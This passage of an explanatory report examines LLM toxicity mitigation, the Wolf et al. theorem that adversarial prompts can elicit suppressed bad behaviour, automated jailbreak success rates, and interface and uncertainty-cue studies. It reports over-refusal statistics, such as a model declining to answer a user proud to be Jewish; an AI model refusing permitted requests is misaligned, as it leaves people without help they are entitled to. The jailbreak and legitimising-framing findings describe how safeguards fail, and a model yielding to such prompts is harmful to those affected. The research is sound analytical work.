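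The researchers then tried several ways of reducing toxicity. One was steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from the direction associated with toxic text while the model is writing. Another was direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of post-training on pairs of better and worse replies. Perspective scored the output from 0 to 100, and lower scores are better:

| Method | Clean data only | 10 percent 4chan |
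|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.12 | 29.07 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.27 | 37.62 |
| DPO | 38.86 | 27.45 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 |

The 4chan posts made the base model more toxic, but every method brought its toxicity below that of the clean model. Weak steering of the 4chan model worked better than strong steering of the clean one and did less damage, with a loss on ordinary web text of 2.65 compared with 2.88. Strong steering of the 4chan model almost eliminated toxicity but raised the loss from 2.62 to 3.23, so the probability that the model typically assigned to the correct next token fell by almost half (e^−0.61 ≈ 0.54).

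With steering, toxicity was lowest when about 10 percent of the training data came from 4chan, and it rose again beyond that. Li, Chen and colleagues call their findings a definitive answer to the question of filtering, which is too strong a claim for a model this small. The versions with 4chan posts were also trained on more text overall, and more informal text, which may explain part of the benefit. Supervised fine-tuning, one of the most common methods, gained very little.

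The experiment still weakens the argument from training data. A more toxic base model led to a less toxic final one, so the share of toxic text in pretraining does not by itself determine how an assistant behaves. The experiment also supports the claim that the ability to produce harmful output remains. An automated attack with 200 harmful requests succeeded 82 percent of the time against the unsteered 4chan model and still succeeded 38.5 percent of the time under strong steering.

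### Making a behaviour rare without removing it

Other experiments support this. Li, Chen and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Lee and others, who found that DPO bypassed the internal mechanism for toxic text but left it in place. Qi and others reported in 2023 that further training can undo much of a model's safety training, even unintentionally.

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, offer a theoretical explanation. They write the model's probability distribution as a mixture:

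P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here P₋ is a badly behaved component, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the weight of the bad component before the model receives a prompt. Post-training can make α very small, but the weights change with the text in the conversation. Wolf and colleagues prove that as long as α is above zero, some prompt exists that makes the model behave almost as badly as P₋. The prompt length that guarantees this grows only with the logarithm of 1/α, so reducing α from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the part of the length that depends on α.

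Any distribution can be split into two components, but the proof also requires that the components remain clearly distinguishable however long the text becomes, and that P₋ behave badly in every context. It further assumes that every sentence has a true score for good or bad behaviour. This assumption suits toxicity poorly, because whether a sentence containing a slur is toxic can depend on whether the slur is quoted or shouted. Nobody can extract the real components from a model, so for their experiments Wolf and colleagues trained a version of Llama 2 to behave badly and used it in place of P₋. The results were consistent with the theory, but they concerned traits such as agreeableness, not toxicity.

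Like the diagonal argument about hallucination, this theorem shows that failures exist, but not how often users encounter them. It covers only the model, so a separate filter or a limit on prompt length could still offer protection. Low probability offers less protection here than it does for hallucination, because some people search for the rare inputs that cause failures. An operator can also accidentally make toxic output more likely, as xAI did with Grok's instructions in July 2025.

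Completely removing a model's ability to represent abusive language would also make the model less useful. It could not recognise abuse for a moderator, translate a threat for a court or write a convincing bigot in a novel.

### Whose norms apply

People often disagree about whether a text is toxic, and Gehman and colleagues note that the identity of the person judging affects the answer. Developers who train a model to avoid toxic output have to adopt somebody's standard, and the resulting errors affect some groups more than others. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open-weight models on four sets of prompts. When a user wrote about being proud to be Jewish, Llama-3-8B declined to respond, on the grounds that a reply might seem discriminatory. Its successor, Llama-3.1-8B, refused 16.32 percent of harmless prompts about Jewish people in one test, about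 twice its overall rate. Protection against real abuse also varied by group. Airavata, a small Indian model, produced harmful content for 8.99 percent of the toxic prompts about mental disability, the highest rate for any group in any model.

Even these measurements depend on a standard for what counts as harmful. Al Hasan and Biswas used two language models as judges, and the two agreed closely about refusals but much less about which answers were harmful.

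No fixed list of words can separate toxic text from acceptable text, but a model can also consider the conversation, and can often distinguish a historian's question from harassment. It cannot verify that the user is a historian, or determine from the text alone which community's standards should apply. Developers have to decide how to handle such cases, and they appear to decide differently. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) examined how models refuse requests in various categories of harm, and found that compliance ranged from 8 percent for Llama-3.1-8B to 38 percent for a version of Qwen3-32B. As a group, the models declined 95 percent of requests about violent crime but only 47 percent of requests for specialised advice.

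### Missed toxicity and over-refusal

Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests, of which 100 would lead to toxic output. A filter gives each request a score from 0 to 1 and blocks those above a threshold. The figures here are invented, but the pattern is general:

| | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests blocked | 95 | 80 |
| Harmful requests missed | 5 | 20 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 495 | 99 |
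| Harmless requests allowed | 9,405 | 9,801 |

At the higher threshold, the filter blocks only 1 percent of harmless requests, but most of the requests it blocks (99 of 179) are harmless because harmless requests are 99 times as common as harmful ones. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 stops 15 more harmful requests and blocks 396 more harmless ones, or about 26 for each harmful request stopped. This is worthwhile only if one toxic output does more damage than 26 unnecessary refusals. The operator of a service for schoolchildren might well think it does, but the operator of an archive for historians of fascism probably would not.

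A better filter could reduce both over-refusal and harmful answers. Across the 21 models that Al Hasan and Biswas tested, the rates of these two errors were almost uncorrelated (r = −0.032). On OR-Bench, whose harmless prompts resemble dangerous ones, Llama-3-8B refused 11.12 percent of the harmless prompts and gave harmful answers to 0.30 percent of the toxic ones. DeepSeek-R1-7B refused only 0.26 percent of the harmless prompts but gave harmful answers to 29.71 percent of the toxic ones. Qwen-2.5-7B had low rates of both errors (0.80 and 0.16 percent), while Airavata had high rates of both (40.70 and 11.70 percent).

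These models are small and no longer new. Al Hasan and Biswas found that models from the same family behaved alike across generations and sizes, and they infer that post-training matters more than architecture. This is plausible, but the differences between families were not statistically significant. Models in a family may also share pretraining data, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of post-training.

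Both kinds of error are now much rarer in the best assistants. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reported tests with harmful and harmless requests in seven languages and 16 policy areas. Without a system prompt, the model avoided assisting with 94.67 percent of the harmful requests and refused none of the harmless ones. With the system prompt of Anthropic's consumer app, it avoided assisting with 99.53 percent of the harmful requests and refused 0.34 percent of the harmless ones.

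If those rates applied to the 10,000 requests above, adding the system prompt would stop about five more harmful requests and cause about 34 unnecessary refusals, or roughly seven for each harmful request stopped. The trade-off remains, but it is less severe than in the invented example. It also varies between models, since Claude Sonnet 5 did worse than Fable 5.1 in the app on both measures.

The test covers much more than toxicity, including illegal drugs, and its requests are not a sample of real traffic. Anthropic also graded its own model. In longer conversations, Anthropic's reviewers found Fable 5.1 somewhat more susceptible than its predecessor to framings that make a harmful request seem legitimate. Judging whether a request is legitimate depends heavily on context that a user can invent.

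### A weaker sense of "intrinsic"

The strongest argument that base models must hallucinate does not carry over to toxicity. The lower bound that Kalai and colleagues derived is a real constraint for birthdays, which follow no pattern. Suppose instead that V contains the acceptable texts and E the toxic ones. A model can learn most of what distinguishes them. Acceptable texts also presumably outnumber toxic ones, so the subtracted term, |V|/|E|, is greater than 1. The bound is then negative, which means the formula does not require the model to produce any toxic output. A base model trained on ordinary web text will produce some because its training text contains some, and developers can change that text.

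When a request is harmless, developers can greatly reduce a model's toxic output without giving up correct answers, because a civil reply is usually available and may be just as useful as an insulting one. By contrast, a model whose training data did not include a person's birthday can only guess or abstain, and abstaining leaves the user without an answer.

Toxicity is intrinsic in the limited sense that a capable language model retains the ability to write abuse, and no known training method reliably prevents all inputs from eliciting it. How often ordinary users see abuse depends mainly on how developers train and deploy the model. Some of the remaining errors are matters of dispute, because groups have different norms about whether a refusal is excessive or reasonably cautious. A more accurate model would not resolve these disputes.

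## What an interface can and cannot change

An interface-level mitigation changes what users see, enter or can do, but does not change the model. Given the same input, the model is as likely as before to invent a legal precedent, write an insult or recite a page of *Harry Potter*. An interface can still reduce harm because it affects which requests people make, which errors they notice and what happens after an error.

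In a hypothetical example, an AI legal assistant answers 1,000 questions about what courts decided in particular cases. For 800 questions, the user uploads the judgment, and the model gets 2 percent wrong. For the other 200, the model answers from memory and gets 30 percent wrong. That makes 76 errors (16 + 60). The designers then add a box that asks for the judgment before the user submits a question, and users upload it for half of those 200. The total drops to 48 errors (18 + 30), although the model's error rate for each kind of question stays the same.

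For each kind of request, the expected harm is

n × e × (1 − c) × h

where n is the number of requests, e is the model's error rate, c is the share of errors that users catch before acting on them, and h is the average harm from an error that they act on. Retraining the model can lower e. An interface can change the other three. The upload box changes n, a link to the judgment may raise c, and an undo button can lower h.

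A warning raises c only if the user wants to avoid the harm. A stalker who receives a woman's telephone number doesn't consider the answer an error. In most of the 499 incidents described earlier, the people harmed were not using the system, so nothing on its screen could have warned them.

### Borderline cases

Many safeguards combine hidden software with something on the screen. One way to classify a safeguard is to ask whether it would still work if nobody looked at the screen. If it would, it belongs to the system around the model.

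A system prompt would still work, because it changes the text the model receives, and so the probabilities of its replies, without involving the user. A settings page where users write their own standing instructions is part of the interface, even if the software adds those instructions to the same hidden system prompt.

In retrieval with visible links, the search can make the answer more accurate, as it did on HalluHard. The links don't change the answer, but they let the reader check it. A study that compares a product with both features to one with neither cannot show which feature helped. To isolate the effect of the links, researchers would have to run the search in both versions and hide the links in one.

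A hidden filter is harder to classify because it changes what users see. But it works without their attention, and they cannot respond to a block they don't know about, so the filter belongs to the system. A message explaining the block, or a button to appeal it, belongs to the interface.

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) counts interface design as part of the system, as Russinovich and colleagues do, and puts education about AI in a separate user-level category. It classifies training a model to say "I'm not sure" as model-level, even though the words appear on the screen.

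### Appropriate reliance in numbers

Ibrahim and colleagues treat overreliance as a behavior rather than a feeling. A programmer who distrusts a chatbot but pastes in its faulty code without reading it has still overrelied on it. Appropriate reliance also requires avoiding the opposite failure, underreliance, in which someone rejects or ignores a good answer.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 50 are wrong. Users catch 20 percent of the wrong answers and accept all the right ones. Designers then add a cue that raises the share of errors caught to 60 percent, but also makes users reject 5 percent of the right answers:

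| | Without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 40 | 20 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 10 | 30 |
| Right answers accepted | 950 | 902 |
| Right answers rejected | 0 | 48 |

The cue halves overreliance, but the number of answers on which users make the right decision falls from 960 to 932. The cue would therefore look like a success in a study that counted only accepted errors and a failure in one that counted all correct decisions.

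The cue leads users to reject about 2.4 right answers for every wrong one, which is probably worthwhile for drug doses but not for a pub quiz. Rejecting a right answer may do little harm, since a user who looks it up elsewhere loses only a few minutes.

The balance gets worse as models improve. If only 5 of the 1,000 answers were wrong and users reacted to the cue in the same way, the cue would stop them from accepting 2 wrong answers and about 50 right ones. Ibrahim and colleagues add that the errors of more capable models are harder to detect because the output looks more convincing. A cue for a very good model therefore has to point only to the few answers that most need checking.

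These counts, like many experiments on reliance, assume that every answer is right or wrong and that users accept or reject it whole. Even under these assumptions, accepting an answer doesn't prove reliance, because the user might have reached the same answer alone. Some researchers therefore record people's answers before and after they see the AI's advice, and count how often they switch.

Reliance is harder to judge in ordinary chatbot use. A user may keep one paragraph, rewrite another and ask three follow-up questions, and career advice may have no correct version to compare it with. Ibrahim and colleagues propose judging reliance by its outcome, so that a user has overrelied if they relied on the model and did not achieve their goal. This definition covers more tasks, but it makes the result depend partly on luck, because someone who follows terrible investment advice may still make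 money.

### Six principles for designers

Weisz, He and colleagues at IBM give designers more specific advice in *Design Principles for Generative AI Applications* (2024), which sets out six principles with four strategies for each. The table gives two strategies per principle.

| Principle | Examples of strategies |
|---|---|
| Design responsibly | Test and monitor for harms; expose or limit abilities beyond the intended use |
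| Design for mental models | Explain that outputs vary; teach effective use |
| Design for appropriate trust and reliance | Show the sources behind an output; slow users down at important decisions |
| Design for generative variability | Offer several outputs; draw attention to the differences |
| Design for co-creation | Help users write requests; let them edit the results |
| Design for imperfection | Make uncertainty visible; collect feedback |

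"Generative variability" means that a model can produce outputs of different character or quality from the same input. This conflicts with an old rule of interface design, that the same action should have the same result. Weisz and colleagues ask designers to help users manage the variation. The image generator DreamStudio, for example, produced four pictures by default and could produce up to ten. It also kept a history of prompts and pictures, which is useful because a user may be unable to produce the same picture again. An experimental tool for translating computer code highlighted where alternative translations differed.

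Variety is more obviously useful for pictures than for facts, because a user can choose among four pictures of a castle by taste, but at most one of four different birthdays for the same person is right.

The principles address some of the four failures more fully than others. Several strategies address hallucination, including showing sources, adding friction and making uncertainty visible. For toxic output, designers can test and monitor a product, restrict what users can ask it to do, and let them report bad replies. There is less advice on copyright. The most relevant strategy is to identify source materials, as Adobe did when it said it trained Generative Fill on stock images, openly licensed work and public-domain content. Users can learn something about the general risk from this, but not whether a particular picture copies another.

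Weisz and colleagues list the disclosure of personal information among the risks of generative AI, but none of their 24 strategies mentions it. One strategy, teaching the system about the user, may even increase the risk. Their example is a ChatGPT form that asked people where they were based and what they did for work.

The researchers developed the principles in four rounds. A literature review produced seven principles, and comments from other researchers and designers raised the number to eight. In the third round, 18 IBM practitioners, nearly all of them designers, each spent about an hour looking for the principles in one of nine commercial products, including ChatGPT, Midjourney and GitHub Copilot. They found 286 examples but complained that the principles overlapped, and the researchers reduced the list to six. Four of the 18, all of whom had looked at image or music generators, thought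 that trust and reliance did not matter for the product they examined.

Two IBM product teams used the principles in workshops, where one came up with 46 design ideas and the other with 56. Fourteen of the original evaluators rated the clarity of the final wording at an average of 4.58 out of 5, up from 4.29 in the earlier round.

These tests show that designers can understand the principles and get ideas from them. But nobody measured whether users accepted fewer false statements or encountered less abuse, so the tests don't show that the resulting products do less harm. The 286 examples don't show this either. Google's chatbot Bard, one of the nine products, displayed a notice that it might give inaccurate information, but we can't tell from the notice how many people checked its answers.

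### The case against prompting

Meredith Ringel Morris, a computer scientist who works on AI and human-computer interaction, argues in *Prompting Considered Harmful* (Communications of the ACM) that prompting itself should be phased out as quickly as possible. Morris writes that it began as a way for engineers to test and debug models and became the standard interface almost by default.

Morris thinks that prompting's resemblance to ordinary conversation misleads people. In conversation, people infer meaning from context and ask when something is unclear. A model's output can change substantially with a change of synonym, spelling or punctuation that a person would ignore. Some of the best prompts for image generators are strings of jargon, and people buy and sell prompts on websites such as PromptBase. Even a purchased prompt may not give the promised result, because the model samples its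 output and developers keep updating the model.

Some products rewrite the user's prompt before the model receives it. Morris gives DALL-E 3 and Gemini as examples and notes that users may be unable to see or control the change. Hidden rewriting is a system-level measure. An interface that showed the new prompt and asked for approval could let the user catch a misunderstanding before the model acted on it.

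Morris suggests several replacements for prompting, including menus, templates, sketching and systems that ask users what they want. These would move some of the work from the user to the software and change which requests people make. A template for legal questions can require the user to supply a court judgment, and a menu without a free-text box gives attackers fewer ways to attempt a jailbreak. But menus are less flexible, since they offer only the tasks their designers thought of.

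*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) still describes prompting as the standard way to use a language model, although Morris expected people to look back on prompts as a fad of the early 2020s. The paper also reports that users consistently struggle to write prompts with enough detail. Researchers call this problem the "gulf of envisioning", meaning the distance between what someone wants to do with a model and the prompt they end up writing.

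The results of Humanity's First Exam suggest that newer models cope better with changes of wording, so this part of the argument is probably weaker now. A better way of asking helps only when the model would otherwise misunderstand the question. The question about Adam Kalai's birthday was already clear to DeepSeek-V3, and a menu would not have supplied the date.

### What a chat window hides

A chat window normally shows one answer, so the user cannot see how much the model's replies vary, and a guess looks the same as a well-established fact. If the window had shown all three of DeepSeek-V3's dates for Kalai's birthday together, the user would have had good reason to doubt them.

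*The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman, 2025) tested this idea with 19 people, nearly all graduate students. Each person considered one question, such as who invented the lightbulb or whether Jupiter is denser than Saturn, and saw three displays in varying order: a single answer from GPT-4, ten answers, and ten answers with similar passages highlighted in the same colour. After each display, they filled in questionnaires about their workload, their trust in the model and how human it seemed.

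The displays made no statistically significant difference to any of the three. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a real effect. The interviews suggest another explanation, that people interpreted the same variation in opposite ways. One participant saw a range of answers and concluded that the model "has no idea what it's talking about", while another thought the variety showed how knowledgeable it was.

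Agreement could mislead people too. One participant said that if the main answer was always the same, "I wouldn't even check Google". But a model can be consistently wrong, as DeepSeek-V3 was when it counted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". One question in the study was a riddle about three women, in which Clarissa is the youngest in her family and has a brother, while Keira is the oldest in hers. Only Clarissa can have an elder brother. Swoopes and colleagues reproduce a set of ten answers, eight of which begin by naming Keira, so a reader who trusted the majority would have chosen the wrong woman.

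Ziems and colleagues cite this study as showing that chat design hides randomness and so makes it hard for users to judge how much to trust a model. Any display that shows a single answer does hide randomness. But the experiment provides only anecdotal evidence that this makes trust harder to judge, and the reported results don't include how many wrong answers people accepted.

### Who does the checking

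Links, cues and multiple answers give users more to do. Critics object that companies are transferring work to their customers, along with the blame when something goes wrong.

The companies' contracts support this complaint. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined the consumer terms of Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Copilot, Le Chat and ChatGPT as they stood on 6 November 2025. Two people read each service's terms and answered 59 questions, and a colleague with experience of legal terms settled disagreements. All six companies made users solely responsible for ensuring that outputs met the rules, including those on copyright and harmful content. None promised accuracy or explained how users could control what the model produced.

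A user cannot realistically meet such an obligation. Pandit and colleagues point out that an output depends on the model, the training data and a hidden system prompt as well as the user's words. Someone who receives a forbidden output can only change the request and hope for a better result. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* made a similar criticism in 2024. Holding users responsible for content about self-harm may be reasonable when they want to spread it, but not when a vulnerable person has turned to the model for help.

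A company can use an on-screen warning as it would a contract term, as evidence that the user knew the risk, though a court may refuse to enforce an unfair term. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) suggests that such warnings give companies only limited protection, since responsibility seems to depend on how an organisation verifies its output as well as on whether it disclosed possible errors. Public opinion may be less favourable to users. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), an experiment with mock jurors, many participants blamed the AI system, but when jurors could not assign fault to the system, they often shifted the blame to its user or the victim.

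People give a different answer when asked who should deal with the risks in general. For *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) surveyed 960 people in the United States, mostly in August 2025. Each participant read one of 24 short scenarios about a fictional chatbot called Waso. In one, a user asks for recipes for a friend with a nut allergy, and Waso suggests a dish that contains nuts. Half of the participants read only about the request and had to imagine what might go wrong.

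Of those replies, 26.7 percent described hallucination and 27.8 percent described other poor or unsatisfactory output. Few mentioned how developers collect and use data, although reported incidents often involve this. People seem most aware of failures they can find by reading the output. An interface that relies on users to notice copied text or a stranger's personal data will therefore have to show them more than the output itself.

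The survey then asked everyone who should address the potential harms. Participants answered in their own words and could name several groups:

| Who should act | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Government and regulators | 48.9% |
| AI companies | 46.7% |
| End users | 11.6% |
| The general public | 7.1% |

In addition, 29.5 percent thought that the work should be shared. The sample does not represent the country, since 93 percent already used generative AI, and participants who left users off the list may still have thought that users had duties. Even so, the answers differ greatly from contracts that make users solely responsible. Li and colleagues warn against "assigning responsibility without power" and call for features that help people verify a model's output.

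It makes sense to leave some of the checking to users, who know what they want and how they will use the output. Weisz and colleagues distinguish flaws in an output, such as a false statement or a bug in code, from a mismatch between the output and what the user wanted. They write that better technology might eliminate the flaws, but the mismatches would remain. For example, an accurate, well-written retirement speech might mention a divorce that the guest of honour would rather forget, and only someone who knows the guest can catch that. A teacher knows whether a quotation containing a slur suits the lesson, and a publisher knows whether it has a licence for a poem.

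This reply covers only errors that depend on the user's purpose or circumstances. Software can check whether a cited case exists, and the answer does not depend on why the lawyer wants the case. A company that leaves that check to the lawyer is open to the critics' complaint, even if it displays a warning. The lawyer has to judge whether a real case supports the client's argument, and the interface can help by prompting them to make that judgment.

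## Showing users how uncertain an answer is

Few people have time to check every answer a chatbot gives them, so it helps to know which ones to doubt. An uncertainty cue is anything that shows users how likely an answer is to be wrong, such as a hedge ("I'm not sure, but"), a percentage, a coloured highlight or a second answer that contradicts the first. In experiments, cues have readily changed how much people trust an answer but have less often improved their final decisions, partly because the software rarely has a good estimate of its own uncertainty.

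### Where an uncertainty signal comes from

Token probabilities are the uncertainty signal that takes the least extra computation, because the model already produces them as it writes. They can mislead because they depend on wording as well as facts. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, and the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.5 as the first word of its reply, "The" 0.3 and "It" 0.2. All three openings may lead to the same correct answer, so the 0.5 reflects a choice between phrasings. False statements can also contain very probable tokens. If a model is wrongly crediting penicillin to Marie Curie and has written "Marie Cu", the next token, "rie", will have a probability close to 1 because it fits the text so far. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) point out in *I'm Not Sure, But* that users may care more about whether an answer is correct or meets their needs than about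 how probable its tokens are.

Restricting the reply removes much of the wording problem. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) gave two models multiple-choice questions and read off the probabilities of the letters A to D, which leave no room for paraphrase. For short answers, they then asked a model whether its proposed answer was true or false and used the probability of "true". Neither method directly covers a five-paragraph reply in which some claims are right and others wrong.

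Software can also estimate uncertainty by asking the model the same question several times and checking whether the replies agree in meaning, so "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" count as the same answer. This takes several times as much computing, and a small number of replies can agree by chance. If a model is equally likely to give either of two answers, three replies will all match a quarter of the time (2 × 0.5³). More replies reduce that risk, but they don't help with a consistent error. A model that repeats a popular misconception in 99 percent of its replies will look almost certain.

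The model can also state its own confidence, as a percentage or in words, even when the provider does not release token probabilities. But the model generates this statement as it does any other text, so the number may not come from any calculation. Kim and colleagues cite work by Mielke and others, who observed that models' use of phrases such as "Obviously" and "I'm not sure, but" often matches their accuracy poorly. According to Steyvers and colleagues, asking a model for its confidence has proved less accurate than reading its token probabilities. Ibrahim and colleagues write that reliable uncertainty estimates are still harder to compute for language models than for older systems that made a single prediction.

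### What readers infer from an ordinary answer

Most chatbots display none of these signals, so readers judge an answer by its prose. Steyvers and colleagues measured how accurately people do this. In their first experiment, 122 people in the United States each saw 40 questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The participants could not see the model's own confidence.

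The researchers used two measures. Expected calibration error sorts the answers into groups by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with the share that was correct:

ECE = Σ (|Bₘ|/N) × |conf(Bₘ) − acc(Bₘ)|

|Bₘ| is the number of answers in group m, and N is the total number of answers. For example, if 60 of 100 answers have a confidence of 0.9 and 80 percent of them are right, while the other 40 have a confidence of 0.5 and half of them are right, the error is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

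The second measure, the area under the curve (AUC), is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. A high AUC is especially important because even a perfectly calibrated cue can't help users decide which answers to check if it gives every answer the same confidence, like the forecast that gives the same chance of rain every day.

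| Model and question type | AUC of the model's own confidence | AUC of readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o, short answers | 0.781 | 0.592 |

Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 answers wrong and a user has time to check the 100 that seem least certain. If confidence follows bell curves of equal width for right and wrong answers, the user would find about 32 of the errors with an AUC of 0.75 and about 16 with an AUC of 0.59. Checking 100 answers at random would find about 10. The model's signal is therefore worth showing to users, although they would still miss about two thirds of the errors.

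The models are old, and the researchers chose questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, so the models were right on only 50 to 63 percent of them. People who expected a chatbot to be right most of the time could therefore overestimate its accuracy by more than they could with today's best assistants.

Readers also responded to the length of an explanation, which has nothing to do with accuracy. In a second experiment, with 179 people, the researchers compared long explanations, short ones, and a version with only the answer and a phrase about certainty. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while the third version had about nine. People trusted the long explanations most, but were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones (an average AUC of 0.54, against 0.57 for the shortest version).

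A conversational manner seems to have a similar effect. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a study by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which people trusted a chatbot more the more conversational it was, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong". The researchers think conversation weakens people's usual assumption that machines lack intuition and a human touch. Sundar also suggests that a reply to a user's exact question feels tailored. An explicit warning therefore has to counteract the trust that a chatbot's fluent, friendly manner encourages.

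### Hedges

The wording of a hedge matters a great deal. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on an answer introduced by various phrases. Here are some of them:

| Phrase | How often people relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| I'm not completely sure, maybe it's | 0% |
| I'm not sure, maybe it's | 4% |
| I'm pretty sure it's | 52% |
| I'm fairly sure it's | 68% |
| I'm pretty certain it's | 80% |
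| I am certain it's | 96% |

All the percentages in the full list are multiples of four, which suggests that 25 people judged each phrase, so small differences between phrases mean little. The large differences are a problem for designers. A model that is right 40 percent of the time might reasonably produce "I'm not sure", but readers then treat the answer as nearly worthless. People also relied on "I'm pretty sure" and "I'm pretty certain" at quite different rates, though the two phrases look interchangeable.

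Hedges had a much weaker effect when they came at the start of a full answer with sources. In September 2023, Kim and colleagues asked 404 people in the United States eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Three groups saw answers from a fictional search engine, which the researchers had adapted from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and four of the eight answers were wrong. One of these groups saw no hedges. For the other two, half the answers began with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). A fourth group saw no AI answers. Everyone could search the web.

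| Group | Agreed with the AI's answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement and raised accuracy by about nine percentage points. In an exploratory analysis, the gain appeared to come from people accepting fewer wrong answers, though they still accepted some.

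The researchers had assigned the hedges at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was right. As many hedged answers were right as wrong, so rejecting them all would not have helped. The improvement must have come from people who looked further. In the first-person group, 34.1 percent reported doing their own search for hedged answers, compared with 23.0 percent for the others. Yet the group's accuracy was nearly the same on both kinds of answer (75.7 and 73.6 percent), so occasional hedges may have made people more careful in general.

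The random hedges helped because the assistant was so inaccurate. People without the assistant were the most accurate and also finished sooner, taking 1.57 minutes per question compared with 2.13 for the group that saw unhedged answers. The hedges recovered most of the accuracy that people lost by using the assistant. If an assistant were right 95 percent of the time, random hedges would mostly lead people to check correct answers.

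The experiment is also weaker evidence for first-person hedges than it first appears. Impersonal hedges did not differ significantly from no hedges, but they also did not differ significantly from first-person hedges in agreement or accuracy. Within each group, the impersonal hedge lowered agreement more, from 84.7 percent on unhedged answers to 70.9 percent on hedged ones, while the first-person hedge lowered it from 79.5 to 73.4 percent. The clearest difference was in people's willingness to use the system again, which averaged 2.91 out of 5 with first-person hedges and 3.36 with impersonal ones. A company might see that as a reason to avoid first-person hedges.

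Microsoft, where four of the five researchers worked, now recommends first-person hedges in its design guidance. It also warns that attempts to reduce overreliance can backfire and need testing with a product's actual users. Its examples include "I am 60% confident that…", which goes further than the experiment did. That number is useful only if the system is right about 60 percent of the time when it shows it.

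Steyvers and colleagues simulated a system whose hedges match the model's confidence. They had already collected readers' reactions to answers phrased as unsure, somewhat sure and sure, and they kept only the reactions to answers whose phrasing matched the model's confidence. In this selection, readers' confidence was better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. However, the readers never used a system that hedged consistently, so they could not learn over time what its phrases meant.

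A model told to sound unsure may also make up reasons for its doubt. In one question from the study, two carts collide and stick together, and the model had to say what they have in common immediately afterwards. GPT-3.5 correctly chose velocity. When the researchers told it to sound unsure, it added that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together. It would have served the reader better to say only "I am not sure".

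### Scores, highlights and argument maps

A hedge at the start of a long answer applies to every claim in it, even if nine are sound and only one is invented. More detailed cues are meant to show which parts are uncertain. Vasconcelos and others tested such cues in code completion, where a model proposes the next lines of a program. They compared highlighting the tokens with the lowest generation probability with highlighting those that a programmer would probably edit. The main lesson is in the paper's title, *Generation probabilities are not enough*. An unusual variable name can have a low probability without being wrong, whereas predicting edits directly targets what a programmer may need to change. Predicting edits requires data on what people edit, which a new product may not have.

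*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared several levels of detail in one experiment. The final sample was 192 people in the United States, nearly all with a university degree and none in a medical job. Each answered eight hard yes-or-no medical questions. They saw answers that GPT-4o mini had written in advance, half of which were wrong. All participants could open links in the answer or search the web in a panel beside it. They were divided equally among four versions of the screen.

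One version displayed no uncertainty. Another had a single bar for the whole answer, with a percentage that the model had stated. A third broke the answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, and displayed them as a diagram with a score for each. The last coloured individual words red according to their token probabilities. If the software had split a word into pieces, it averaged their log probabilities and calculated

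uncertainty = 1 − exp(average log probability)

so a word made of two pieces with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 received a score of 0.4 (1 − √0.36). Users could set a threshold to hide the fainter highlights.

| Display | Agreed with the AI | Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 4.25 | 65.7% |
| One score | 65.7% | 4.09 | 61.7% |
| Argument diagram | 66.9% | 3.96 | 64.6% |
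| Highlighted words | 73.0% | 4.16 | 64.8% |

None of the displays significantly changed accuracy. Highlighting words made people agree with the AI more often, by similar amounts whether it was right (88.6 percent, against 82.7 without a display) or wrong (57.3 against 51.7). The extra correct answers they accepted therefore roughly cancelled out the extra wrong ones. One possible explanation is that most words in fluent prose are easy to predict, so most of a false answer stays unmarked and looks approved. Some participants used the colours to decide what to check, while others called them "visual noise".

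With the argument diagram, by contrast, participants clicked a link on 32 percent of questions, compared with 56 percent without a display, and searched the web on 25 percent, compared with 34. They did not agree with the AI more often. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the diagram as a kind of internal check instead of consulting outside sources. But the diagram and its scores came from the same model as the answer, so the same error could produce both a false answer and a tidy set of arguments for it.

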